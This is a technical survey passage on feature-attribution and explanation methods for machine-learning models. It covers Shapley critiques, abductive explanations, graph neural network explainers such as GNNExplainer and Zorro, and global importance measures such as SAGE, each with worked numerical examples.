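L2X, which Chen, Song, Wainwright and Jordan published in 2018, uses one network to select a fixed number of features, k, and a second to reproduce the explained model's output from only those features. Training the two together favours subsets that contain as much information as possible about that output. A hard mask has no useful gradient, so L2X uses a soft approximation during training.

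INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary between inputs. A selector network gives each feature a probability and samples a binary mask from these probabilities. A second network predicts the label from the selected features, and a third predicts it from all the features. The selector's loss grows with the gap between these two networks' errors and with the number of features selected, so selecting a feature lowers the loss only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

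A selector trained together with the network that reads its subsets can encode the answer in its choice of features. Suppose it uses all five columns to work out the lender's decision, then shows only the number of accounts for applicants the lender refuses and only the credit history for everyone else. The second network can predict every decision correctly from which column is visible, without using the value in it. The subsets then look highly informative, even though the number of accounts has almost no effect on the lender's model.

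Jethani and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and proposed training the second network separately, on subsets chosen at random. During training, which column is visible is then unrelated to the decision, so the network has to learn from the values. If it is later given only an applicant's number of accounts, it predicts poorly, and the selector gets no reward for signalling the decision through its choice of column. A network trained this way can also test the subsets of an existing selector.

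### The logical critique of Shapley scores

Abductive explanations give a strict definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant to a prediction if at least one abductive explanation contains it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares this definition with exact Shapley values. One of its examples is a model with three features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs the value of feature 2 if feature 1 is 1, and the value of feature 3 if feature 1 is 0.

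At the input (1, 1, 1), the model outputs 1. The abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three features are relevant. At (1, 0, 1), it outputs 0 and the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}, because feature 3 has no effect as long as feature 1 stays at 1. If all eight inputs are equally common, the Shapley values are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
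| Relevant? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score at (1, 0, 1) | −0.25 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Relevant? | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first case, a relevant feature gets a score of zero, and in the second, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. Feature 1 gets zero in the first case because its effects cancel. Adding it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 when only feature 2 is known, and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5 when only feature 3 is known. Adding it to any other set of known features doesn't change the expected output.

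*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no features. Marques-Silva and Huang consider this a serious risk in fields such as medical diagnosis, where a ranking could direct people to the wrong causes of a prediction. In separate experiments, Huang and Marques-Silva found that the SHAP software's ranking almost never matched that of exact Shapley values, so users also face approximation error.

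One objection is that these examples are tiny and that other versions of the Shapley value might do better. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that nobody can realistically compute exact Shapley values for complex classifiers, and that initial experiments with fixed baselines gave results that looked even worse. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) argues that the problem persists in models that meet a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change.

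A more basic reply is that the two kinds of explanation serve different purposes. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) drew this distinction before the critique appeared: sufficient subsets show why the model gave a prediction, and scores measure how much each feature influenced it. The score of feature 3 at (1, 0, 1) is correct as an average. If nothing else is known, learning that feature 3 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.75. The score is misleading only to someone who takes a nonzero value to mean that this prediction depended on feature 3.

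The reply defends the formula but not that common reading of it, so the critique still applies whenever people ignore a feature because its score is zero. Relevance, however, omits the size and sign of each contribution, as does any list of features without scores. It also depends on which values are possible and on the exact cutoff, since credit history became relevant when the approval cutoff moved from 0.45 to 0.49.

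### Turning subsets back into scores

The conflict disappears if the value function v(S) is 1 when S is sufficient and 0 when it is not. An irrelevant feature then always has a Shapley value of zero, because adding it never makes an insufficient subset sufficient, and a relevant feature always has a positive one. In the three-feature example, the scores become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at (1, 1, 1), and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 at (1, 0, 1). The Shapley axioms are therefore compatible with logical relevance, and the conflict comes from using an average output as the value function.

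Formal feature attribution is simpler, scoring each feature by the share of all abductive explanations that contain it. The refused applicant has only one abductive explanation, so the three features in it (income, debt ratio and missed payments) each score 1 and the other two score 0.

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2024) show in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* why one subset may not be enough. In their example, a lender approves an applicant who meets any of three conditions: being over 20 and borrowing for education, having a credit score above 700, or having more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three has the abductive explanations {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Someone who sees only {age, purpose} cannot tell that the credit score alone would have been enough for approval.

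Formal feature attribution gives all four features 1/3, because each appears in one set out of three. Biradar and colleagues argue that credit score should count for more than age, since it is enough by itself. Two of their indices have this effect:

- The Deegan-Packel index gives each feature 1/size for every abductive explanation that contains it, and adds these up.
- The responsibility index uses only the smallest abductive explanation that contains the feature, and gives the feature 1/size.

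Both indices give a score of 1 to credit score and bank balance, and ½ to age and purpose. They differ when a feature appears in several sets, because only the Deegan-Packel index raises the feature's score for the repetition. Biradar and colleagues also report that their scores detected biases in models built to fool LIME and SHAP. An abductive explanation comes from the structure of the model and covers every possible input, so it does not depend on a sample of altered records.

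All of these scores treat insufficient subsets as equally worthless, although some subsets come much closer to guaranteeing the prediction than others. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) measures how close they come by counting adversarial examples. Each adversarial example differs from the original input in exactly the features of one contrastive explanation and gets a different prediction. Fixing any one of those features rules the example out.

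In one example, the contrastive explanations are {1, 2}, with one adversarial example, {1, 3}, with four, and {2, 3}, with two. Every pair of features is also an abductive explanation, so formal feature attribution gives each feature a score of 2/3. The Shapley version of the new score divides the adversarial examples of each contrastive explanation equally between its features. Feature 1 therefore gets credit for 2.5 of the seven examples, feature 2 for 1.5 and feature 3 for 3. The published formula then divides these numbers by three, the number of contrastive explanations.

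A second version uses the Banzhaf index, which gives every subset of the other features equal weight instead of averaging over the orders in which features can be added. The two versions agree here because each contrastive explanation has two features. With three features in an explanation, the Shapley version would give each a third of the credit and the Banzhaf version a quarter, so the Banzhaf scores would not add up to the total. For a decision tree, both versions take time polynomial in the number of paths, whereas formal feature attribution may have to list exponentially many abductive explanations.

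## Attribution on graphs

The parts of a graph are connected, so removing one can change how a model processes the rest. Removing a column from a loan application, by contrast, leaves the other columns unchanged.

Attribution on graphs is applied to graph neural networks, which pass messages between nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and each atom starts with a list of numbers for attributes such as its element and charge. Each layer combines the messages from an atom's bonded neighbors and uses them to update that atom's numbers. After two layers, an atom's numbers also depend on atoms two bonds away. To classify the whole molecule, for example as toxic, the network can add up the numbers of all the atoms and compute a logit from the total.

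A prediction about a molecule may depend on the presence of a nitrogen atom, on a bond that closes a ring or on the charge of one atom, so an attribution method can score nodes, edges or attributes. Two molecules can contain the same atoms but differ in their bonds, and node scores do not directly show which bond made the difference.

### Masks on a graph

A soft mask on a graph can apply to edges, nodes or attributes. For example, an edge with a weight of 0.3 passes on 30% of its message. A hard mask keeps or drops each part, so it selects a subgraph.

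Analysts often convert one kind of mask into another to compare methods. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, turn edge weights into node weights by giving half of each edge's weight to each of its two nodes. This favours well-connected nodes. A node with four edges of weight 0.3 gets 0.6, while one whose only edge has weight 0.9 gets 0.45.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer learns a soft mask for one prediction in five steps:

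1. Give each edge a trainable number w, and squash it into a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, m = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).
2. Multiply each edge's messages by its weight, run the network, and record the probability p of the class it predicted for the intact graph.
3. Compute the loss, −log p + λ₁ × (sum of the weights) + λ₂ × (average of H(m)), where H(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m).
4. Change the numbers w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 100 times.
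5. Keep the edges whose weights exceed a cutoff. These edges form the explanatory subgraph.

The first term of the loss preserves the prediction, and the second penalises large masks. The third penalises weights near 0.5, since H is 0.69 for a weight of 0.5 but 0.20 for 0.95. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ control the strength of the two penalties. The method can learn a mask for node attributes in the same way.

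As with learned image masks, the weights do not measure contributions to the output. If either of two bonds is enough for the prediction, the size penalty favours keeping only one, and the random starting values may decide which. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) found in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that repeated runs on the same graph often ranked the edges very differently. In a separate pilot, they could not confirm that the rankings had settled even after 1,600 rounds of training.

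### PGExplainer, SubgraphX and Zorro

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each prediction, whereas PGExplainer trains one explainer on many graphs. The explainer gives each edge a weight based on the numbers that the graph network computed for the two nodes the edge connects. Explaining a new graph then takes only one pass, but the method requires access to the network's internal values and does not score attributes.

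SubgraphX searches directly for a subgraph. It starts from the whole graph and removes nodes step by step, giving more search time to the removals that have looked most promising so far. It rates each candidate with an approximate Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as one player. A candidate is a set of connected nodes and every edge between them, so in a molecule the search cannot drop a bond and keep both of its atoms.

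Zorro, the method of Funke and colleagues, builds a hard mask of nodes and attributes. It starts with an empty mask and repeatedly adds the node or attribute that best preserves the prediction when it replaces everything outside the mask with random values of the same attribute from elsewhere in the dataset. The fidelity of a mask is the share of these random replacements that leave the prediction unchanged, which Zorro estimates from 100 samples. Zorro stops once the fidelity exceeds a threshold τ. Fidelity resembles the precision of a probabilistic abductive explanation.

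Random fillings avoid a problem with filling in zeros. Suppose a model predicts class 1 if the values of four nodes sum to at least 0. Setting every node to 0 gives class 1, so even an empty explanation appears to be enough. Setting one node to −1 instead changes the prediction.

None of these four methods gives signed scores. SubgraphX computes a signed Shapley value, but only for a whole subgraph. For signed scores, an analyst can use gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. Funke and colleagues measured the running times below on a small artificial graph. The times are for explaining one node and exclude any prior training of the explainer.

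| Method | Result | Signed scores? | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Soft mask on edges and attributes | No | 0.30 |
| PGExplainer | Soft mask on edges | No | 0.05 |
| SubgraphX | Connected subgraph | No | 4,895 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | Hard mask on nodes and attributes | No | 15 |
| Gradient × input | Scores for attributes, which can be added up for each node | Yes | 0.01 |

### Earlier experiments with cutoffs and removal

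The 2021 Zorro experiments used thresholds of 0.85 and 0.98 on Cora, a citation network whose papers each have 1,433 word attributes. For one common type of neural network, the higher threshold raised the average fidelity from 0.87 to 0.97. The typical explanation grew from about four nodes and seven attributes to about five nodes and 15 attributes.

On an artificial graph with planted five-node groups connected in the shape of a house, the stricter threshold lowered the share of selected nodes that belonged to the house from 0.95 to 0.90. For methods that return soft masks, Funke and colleagues kept the five highest-ranked nodes because the house has five, but someone explaining real data would not know how many to keep. On Cora, the entropy of GNNExplainer's attribute mask, which measures how widely weight is spread, equalled the maximum for 1,433 attributes to two decimal places, so any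 cutoff would have had to separate almost equal weights.

Two years later, *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) compared two ways of removing edges. Soft removal sets an edge's weight to zero but leaves the edge in the graph, while hard removal deletes the edge and can also reduce the number of nodes. The comparison used MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Amara and colleagues removed 90% of the edges, starting with those that annotations mark as important, and then trained the network further on what remained. Accuracy fell by 10% with soft removal and by 28% with hard removal. Elsewhere the paper gives a drop of 0.18 for the same hard removal, so the exact gap is uncertain. Amara and colleagues suggest that the network can still learn from edges whose weights are zero.

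The network was trained further after edges were removed, because a graph with missing edges may be unlike anything in its training data. Without this step, accuracy fell even when the edges marked as unimportant were removed first. With further training, the edges chosen by several methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, were no more informative than random edges. But further training changes the network, which may learn to rely on other edges. The result therefore shows which edges carry information about the task, and is weaker evidence about which edges the original network used.

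### Two ways to remove an edge

Di Mauro and colleagues also compare two kinds of removal, but they leave the trained network unchanged. In most graph networks, each layer updates a node v by computing

new state of v = update( old state of v, Σ c_uv × message from u )

where the sum covers the neighbours u of v, and the coefficient c_uv sets how strongly each message counts. Structural deletion takes an edge out of the graph and recomputes the coefficients of the edges that remain. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero and keeps all the coefficients as they were.

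Suppose an atom receives the messages 6, 3 and 3, and the analyst removes the edge that carries the 6:

| | Network that averages messages | Network that adds messages |
|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 4 | 12 |
| Structural deletion | 3 | 6 |
| Message suppression | 2 | 6 |

In the averaging network, deletion raises the coefficients of the other two messages from ⅓ to ½, while suppression leaves them at ⅓. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and suppression always give the same output if adding a zero message never changes the combined message and no coefficient depends on which other edges exist. GIN, which adds up messages, meets both conditions. GCN and GATv2 do not, because GCN scales messages by the number of edges at each node and GATv2's attention weights sum to 1 over a node's neighbours.

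An explanation method that removes edges to compute its scores uses one of these two kinds of removal, as does any test of those scores. In the experiment, Di Mauro and colleagues scored edges with Integrated Gradients by giving each edge a gate that opens gradually from 0 to 1. Placing the gate before the network computes its coefficients gives a structural ranking, and placing it on the finished message gives a message ranking. In both cases, the scores are signed and sum to the difference in output between fully open and fully closed gates. The researchers then removed the top 10% to 50% of edges in each ranking, once by deletion and once by suppression, and measured the fall in the logit over this whole range.

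The task in all nine datasets is to classify whole graphs. Four datasets are artificial, and the other five contain molecules or online discussions. Each combination of dataset and network type had 40 trained networks with two to five layers, each tested on up to 50 graphs. For GIN, deletion and suppression gave logits within 0.00001 of each other, as the proof implies. Excluding one dataset on which the networks had learned too little left 11 combinations with GCN or GATv2, and the table shows five of them. A positive number means that the ranking built with the same kind of removal as the test caused the larger fall.

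| Dataset and network | Lead of structural ranking, tested by deletion | Lead of message ranking, tested by suppression |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

In nine of the 11 combinations, each ranking did better on the test that matched it. In the other two, shown in the last two rows, the message ranking did better on average in both tests. A ranking has an advantage, as expected, when the test uses the kind of removal that produced it. A comparison of two explanation methods can therefore depend on a software library's default, which a paper may not mention.

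The results also depend on how the test treats edges and measures the output. An undirected edge carries messages in both directions, and the main test ranked and removed each direction separately. With the two directions treated as one unit, each ranking won its matching test in all 11 combinations. With the probability of the class measured instead of its logit, this still happened in nine combinations, but they were not the same nine as in the main test.

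Di Mauro and colleagues repeated part of the work with GNNExplainer, whose usual implementation weights the finished messages. Deletion and suppression gave clearly different results for the same ranking in seven of the 11 combinations, but the method with the larger effect varied. When they built a structural version of GNNExplainer, each version did better than the other on its matching test in only four combinations. They treat these results as exploratory because the rankings varied widely between runs.

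The right kind of removal depends on the question. Deletion is suited to asking what the network would predict if a bond did not exist, though the resulting molecule may be chemically implausible. Suppression is suited to asking whether the network used the message passed along the bond, but it can produce internal values that never occurred in training.

### Edge gradients against random edges

An explanation should at least do better than randomly chosen edges. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to eight node-classification models on eight datasets in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*. For each test node, they selected the 10% of edges within two steps that had the strongest gradients, then measured how far the model's confidence fell without these edges and how well the prediction was preserved with only these edges.

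The score combines the two results in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. If confidence falls by 0.4 without the selected edges and by 0.1 with only those edges, the score is the harmonic mean of 0.4 and 0.9 (1 − 0.1), which is 0.55. If the corresponding values for random edges are 0.1 and 0.6, their score is 0.17. The lead over random is then 0.38, or 38 on the scale Guo and colleagues use.

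The average lead was 31.3 for GFT, 27.2 for GraphSAGE and 24.3 for GIT, compared with at most 14.0 for each of the other five models. GFT and GIT are recent models pretrained on many graphs, while GraphSAGE is an older network that learns each task separately. The lead also varied between datasets. For GraphMAE, it was 25.4 on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, and 1.2 on Tolokers, a network of online workers.

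Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few models have edge gradients that consistently beat random edges. Their figures fit a milder conclusion, that gradients usually beat random edges but often by little. This differs from the GInX-Eval result, but GInX-Eval classified whole graphs and trained the network further after each removal. The 2026 comparison also applies a single explanation method to different models, so a small lead could come from a model that relies evenly on many edges rather than from wrong gradients.

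### Explanations as a guide for training

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, test explanations by training new networks with them. If an explanation has found the part of a molecule that causes a property, a network that concentrates on this part should still work on unfamiliar molecules. The test has four steps:

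1. Train a network on one part of the data, such as the lightest quarter of the molecules, and explain its predictions.
2. Find the connected pattern that occurs most often in the explanations, and mark every node that belongs to a copy of it.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the gradients of all unmarked nodes.
4. Test both networks on the other parts of the data, such as heavier molecules.

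An explanation method's score is the percentage by which the guided network outperforms the ordinary one, so an improvement in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77 scores 10. The study trained 11,200 networks on two artificial and two molecular datasets, with eight explanation methods.

Guidance from the planted patterns or from experts' annotations usually improved performance. With one type of network, the gains in the main comparison ranged from 0.01% to 10.58%. With another, the annotations reduced performance on two splits of one molecular dataset. On MUTAG, most of the eight explanation methods also improved performance, but much less than the annotations did, and gradient × input sometimes reduced it.

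Many methods scored exactly zero on graphs with planted triangles, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to their own procedure. The most common pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. In those cases the procedure marked every node, so the penalty applied to none of them and the guided network was the same as the ordinary one. For each split, they also report the best result among the shifted test sets, which is more favourable than reporting the average.

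The test measures whether an explanation points to causes in the data, which is different from faithfulness. If a network relies on a spurious pattern, a faithful explanation of it scores poorly because it guides the new network towards that pattern.

### A network built for exact node scores

Most of the methods above explain a network without changing it. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (July 2026) instead changes the network so that Integrated Gradients can be computed exactly. The network, PolyGIN, is a version of GIN that replaces each ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned, so its logit is a polynomial in the node attributes.

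Each block of the network can double the degree of the polynomial, so after L blocks the logit has degree at most 2^L and its slopes have degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration, is exact with m points for polynomials up to degree 2m − 1, so 2^(L−1) points are enough. With one block, the slope changes at a constant rate between the baseline and the input, so its value at the midpoint is its exact average. With the four blocks used in the experiments, eight points are enough, and only rounding error remains.

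Summing each node's attribute scores gives a signed node score, and the node scores still satisfy completeness. PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary GIN's on all five datasets, although it sometimes needed more training, such as 800 passes through the data instead of 100 on one set of molecules. In tests that removed the attributes of the highest-scoring nodes or kept only those attributes, the method outperformed GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and three others.

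The method is exact for logits in networks of this kind, but not for probabilities or for networks with ReLUs or attention. It also scores node attributes against a baseline of zeros while keeping every edge in place, so it cannot show what a particular bond contributed.

### Planted motifs as ground truth

Researchers like to test explanations on artificial graphs because they know which part of each graph determines its label. In BA-2Motifs, for example, each random graph contains either a five-node house or a five-node ring, and the label depends on which one it contains. They often count an explanation as correct if it marks this planted pattern, or motif. This can be misleading because the network may predict the label from something other than the motif.

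A house is a ring of five nodes with one extra edge, so a network could tell the two apart by detecting that edge alone. The other five edges of the house would then have no special role. If the random parts of the graphs all have the same number of edges, the network could also count the edges in the whole graph. A faithful explanation would spread its scores over the entire graph, and the test would mark it as wrong. A network might also predict "ring" whenever it detects no house, without responding to the ring.

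The Zorro experiments show that agreement with a motif can also arise without learning. In the artificial graph with planted houses, 94% of the nodes that the gradient ranked highest belonged to the house when the network still had random weights, and 87% did after 2,000 rounds of training. Funke and colleagues note that this task mainly required the network to tell two communities of nodes apart. The gradients may have favoured the house simply because its nodes are close to the node being explained.

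Annotations on real molecules have a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the substructures experts mark may not cover everything a network can use to predict the label, such as spurious correlations in the dataset.

More careful design can rule out some shortcuts. Di Mauro and colleagues built Synth-Dist so that every graph contains two houses and the label depends on the distance between them, which makes counting houses or nodes useless. The annotation marks both houses and the shortest path between them. GIN's accuracy on this task rose from 62% with two layers to 100% with five, because messages travel only one step per layer. The annotation is a plausible description of what the five-layer network uses. The two-layer network cannot pass a message along a path longer than two steps, so an explanation that marked the whole of such a path would match the annotation but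 misdescribe the network.

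## From local scores to global importance

The lender may want to know which columns matter across all its applicants, as well as why it refused one of them. The usual approach is to compute an attribution vector for each of many applicants and combine the vectors. Other measures use the model's errors over the whole dataset and do not explain individual predictions.

### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

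Most authors use "local" for one input and "global" for a dataset, but Ancona and colleagues use "local" for sensitivity and "global" for contribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) follow this second usage in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* and recommend comparing local and global methods separately.

The two distinctions are independent, so all four combinations exist. For debt ratio in the loan model, they are:

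| | One applicant | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | The slope at this applicant's values | The average size of the slope |
| **Contribution** | The score of −0.25 | The average size of the score |

Ancona and colleagues would call the whole second row "global", but most authors would use that word for the second column. From here on, "local" and "global" have their more common meanings.

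### Averaging the scores in a column

If income has an attribution of −0.10 for one applicant and +0.10 for another, the signed mean is 0, which wrongly suggests that the model ignores income. The mean absolute value is 0.10, the amount by which income typically moves the credit score.

This cancellation is unavoidable in the loan model. Each score is a weight times the applicant's difference from the average, and these differences sum to zero over all applicants. Every column therefore has a signed mean of 0, however large its weight. The same happens in any model that adds separate effects of independent features, if the baseline is the average over the same data. Signed means are more useful for a subgroup. If debt ratio had a signed mean of −0.12 among refused applicants, their debts would have lowered their credit scores by 0.12 on average, compared with the average applicant.

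Analysts usually report the mean absolute value:

I_j = ( |φ_1j| + |φ_2j| + … + |φ_mj| ) / m

where φ_ij is the score of feature j for input i, and m is the number of inputs. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), for example, uses mean absolute SHAP values on held-out data to rank the features of tiny fat particles that carry drugs. It trains three kinds of model and combines their scores into one ranking. Some of its columns record whether another value is missing, and the study merges their scores with those of the original columns. In general, the order of such steps matters. If two merged columns score +0.2 and −0.2 for one input, adding them before taking absolute values gives 0, and adding them afterwards gives 0.4.

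The mean absolute value contains no information about direction, and some important features have no single direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this with a model of the form

f = a(x₁² − 1) + c x₂

where the features are independent, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and x₁ is symmetric around 0. If a is large enough, x₁ has the higher mean absolute SHAP value. But very low and very high values of x₁ both raise the output, so the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0 in x₁. Kim and colleagues propose to list each top-ranked feature's importance beside its coefficient in a linear model fitted to the original model's outputs. Their table also includes the coefficient's uncertainty and a measure of how well the linear model reproduces the outputs. If the fit is poor, the coefficients say little about the original model.

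A feature that matters a lot to a few people can also have a low average score. Suppose the lender adds a column for past bankruptcy, which lowers the credit score by 0.50 and applies to 1% of applicants. Relative to the average, the column scores about −0.495 for those applicants and +0.005 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is only about 0.01. The column would rank near the bottom, even though a bankruptcy would lower an otherwise average applicant's credit score from 0.60 to about 0.10.

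Random error causes the opposite problem by making a column with no effect appear to matter. If KernelSHAP estimates such a column's scores with a typical error of 0.05, the positive and negative errors cancel in the signed mean but not in the mean absolute value, which settles near 0.04 for normally distributed errors. Taking more samples for each applicant lowers this figure, but adding more applicants does not. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes procedures for certifying a top-k set, which also work for global scores.

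### Groups of similar explanations

One way to avoid hiding a minority is to report several typical explanations. Global Attribution Mapping, which Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, does this in four steps:

1. Convert each attribution vector to shares of absolute value.
2. Measure the distance between every two vectors by comparing how they rank the features, with more weight on features that have large shares.
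3. Divide the vectors into K groups with K-medoids, a clustering method that represents each group by its most central member.
4. Report each central vector together with the number of inputs in its group.

An analyst can choose K with the silhouette score, which compares how similar the vectors are within groups and between them.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two features, A and B. Only A predicted the class for some inputs, and only B did for the rest. They trained a small neural network and explained 2,000 of its test predictions with LIME. When A was the useful feature for half of the data, the method found groups of 953 and 1,047 inputs. A's share of the total attribution was 93% in the first group's central vector and 5% in the second's. When A was useful for 75% of the data, the larger group contained 72% of the inputs. In the first case, a single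 average over all inputs would have shown A and B as about equally important, which is true of hardly any individual prediction.

They also explained 1,000 predictions from a network that classified mushrooms as poisonous or not. With DeepLIFT scores, the method found three groups. Spore-print colour was the most important feature for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the others. The top features varied slightly depending on the baseline.

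These distances can be smaller between very different vectors than between similar ones. In one version, each pair of features whose order differs between two vectors adds w_A × w_B to the distance, where w_A is the product of feature A's shares in the two vectors. The vectors (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) have their large shares on different features, yet their distance is only 0.003. The vectors (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) are much more alike, but their distance is 0.061. The other version of the distance has the same problem. Converting scores to absolute shares also removes their signs, so an applicant whom income helped and one whom it hurt end up in the same group if their shares match.

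LIME's global method, submodular pick, selects real cases for a person to read. It gives each feature a global importance, which for text is the square root of the sum of its absolute scores over all inputs. It then picks a fixed number of inputs whose explanations together cover as much of this importance as possible. Finding the best selection would take too long, so the method repeatedly adds the input that increases coverage the most. Suppose one applicant's explanation contains debt ratio and income, a second contains those two and missed payments, and a third contains only credit history. If the method can pick two applicants, it selects the second and third. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this selection does not show how many inputs each case represents.

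Looking at only a few cases can mislead a reader even if every explanation is correct. In the film review that Zhou and colleagues examined, the word "for" had a SHAP score of −0.02, and a reader might conclude that the classifier ignores common function words. Across the dataset, only 64% of these words scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

### Why pixel positions cannot be averaged

The third column of the loan table contains every applicant's credit history, so an average over that column has a clear meaning. In photographs, however, the same pixel position can show different things: the pixel 50 rows down and 80 columns across may show a horse's ear in one and sky in the next. Averaging the heat maps of many horse photographs therefore mostly shows where photographers tend to place horses. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues restrict their method to features with well-defined meanings.

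Scores can be averaged by position when the images are aligned. For example, researchers can fit brain scans to a common template so that each position corresponds to the same region in every person. Node scores can likewise be averaged across brain networks when the nodes stand for the same regions in everyone, but not across different molecules, because the fifth atom in one has no counterpart in another.

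Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), introduced by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, groups similar heat maps instead of averaging them. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heat map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common small size and clusters them. A person then looks at examples from each cluster to find out what the classifier responded to.

SpRAy was applied to a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a line of text naming their source. One kind of heat map highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the source tag near the edge of the picture. Removing the tag from such a photograph stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier predict "horse". Test accuracy had not exposed the problem because the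 test images came from the same collection and also contained the tag.

The shrunken maps keep each score's approximate position, which suits a tag that usually appears in the same place. If the tag appeared in a different place in every photograph, its heat maps would look less alike and clustering might not group them. The clusters also do not show which strategies are legitimate and which are flawed, so a person has to recognise that the text is not part of a horse.

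### Importance based on errors

An average of SHAP scores describes what moves the model's output, regardless of whether the output is right. Permutation importance measures what a feature contributes to accuracy. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's average error on a dataset with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each row gets another row's value, and measure the error again.
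3. Report the increase in error, usually averaged over several shuffles.

SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), instead applies the Shapley formula to the error. Its value function is

v(S) = constant − average loss when only the features in S are known

where the loss measures the error of one prediction. To predict without the missing features, SAGE averages the model's output over possible values for them. According to *iSAGE* (2023), a version for data that arrive continuously, the SAGE values sum to the improvement in loss over always giving the mean prediction. Computing SHAP values for the loss of every individual prediction and averaging them gives a similar measure, but takes more computation.

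The difference between explaining outputs and explaining errors shows up clearly in an overfitted model, which has learned accidental patterns in its training data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The outcome is x₁ plus a random error of +0.5 or −0.5, and x₂ is pure noise. In a small training set, however, the error happens to be +0.5 whenever x₂ is +1, and −0.5 whenever x₂ is −1. The model

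f = x₁ + 0.5x₂

then fits the training data perfectly. With squared error as the loss, and assuming that all four combinations of the two features are equally common in the training data, the measures are:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ (noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, training data | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, new data | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance, training data | 2 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance, new data | 2 | 0 |
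| SAGE, training data | 1 | 0.25 |
| SAGE, new data | 1 | −0.25 |

The SHAP value of x₂ is 0.5 or −0.5 for every input, so its mean absolute value is half that of x₁. Using held-out data doesn't change this, because SHAP values don't depend on the true outcomes. On new data, the permutation importance of x₂ is zero, since replacing one noise value with another doesn't change how accurate the predictions are. Its SAGE value is negative because fixing x₂ at its average would lower the squared error from 0.50 to 0.25. Neither of these error-based measures reveals the problem when computed on the training data.

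The noise feature is important to the model and useless for prediction. *Null importance* distinguishes these two properties and gives an example in which they differ in another way. Two columns are always equal, the outcome equals their shared value, and the model predicts their average. The model uses both columns, but an analyst could delete either one and train an equally good model on the other. LOCO (leave one covariate out), which retrains the model without the feature, would therefore give each column zero importance, yet deleting both would remove all the information the model needs. Permutation importance gives both columns positive values, but it does so by creating rows in which they differ, and such rows never occur in the data.

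The dispute over how to fill in missing features also applies to SAGE. With conditional removal, SAGE can assign importance to a column that the model never reads, which *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises. Citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, Sarpong and Commey warn more generally that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee that the highest-scoring features make a good subset for training a model.

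### When the average is zero but the feature matters

Scientists often use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features deserve attention. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) cite a study of wastewater treatment that examined the top four of 32 features, and a study predicting alcohol misuse from brain images that kept features with at least twice the average importance. Most such studies concentrate on the top-ranked features and are careful about discarding the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that discarding low-ranked features is not safe, even when all of their scores are exactly zero.

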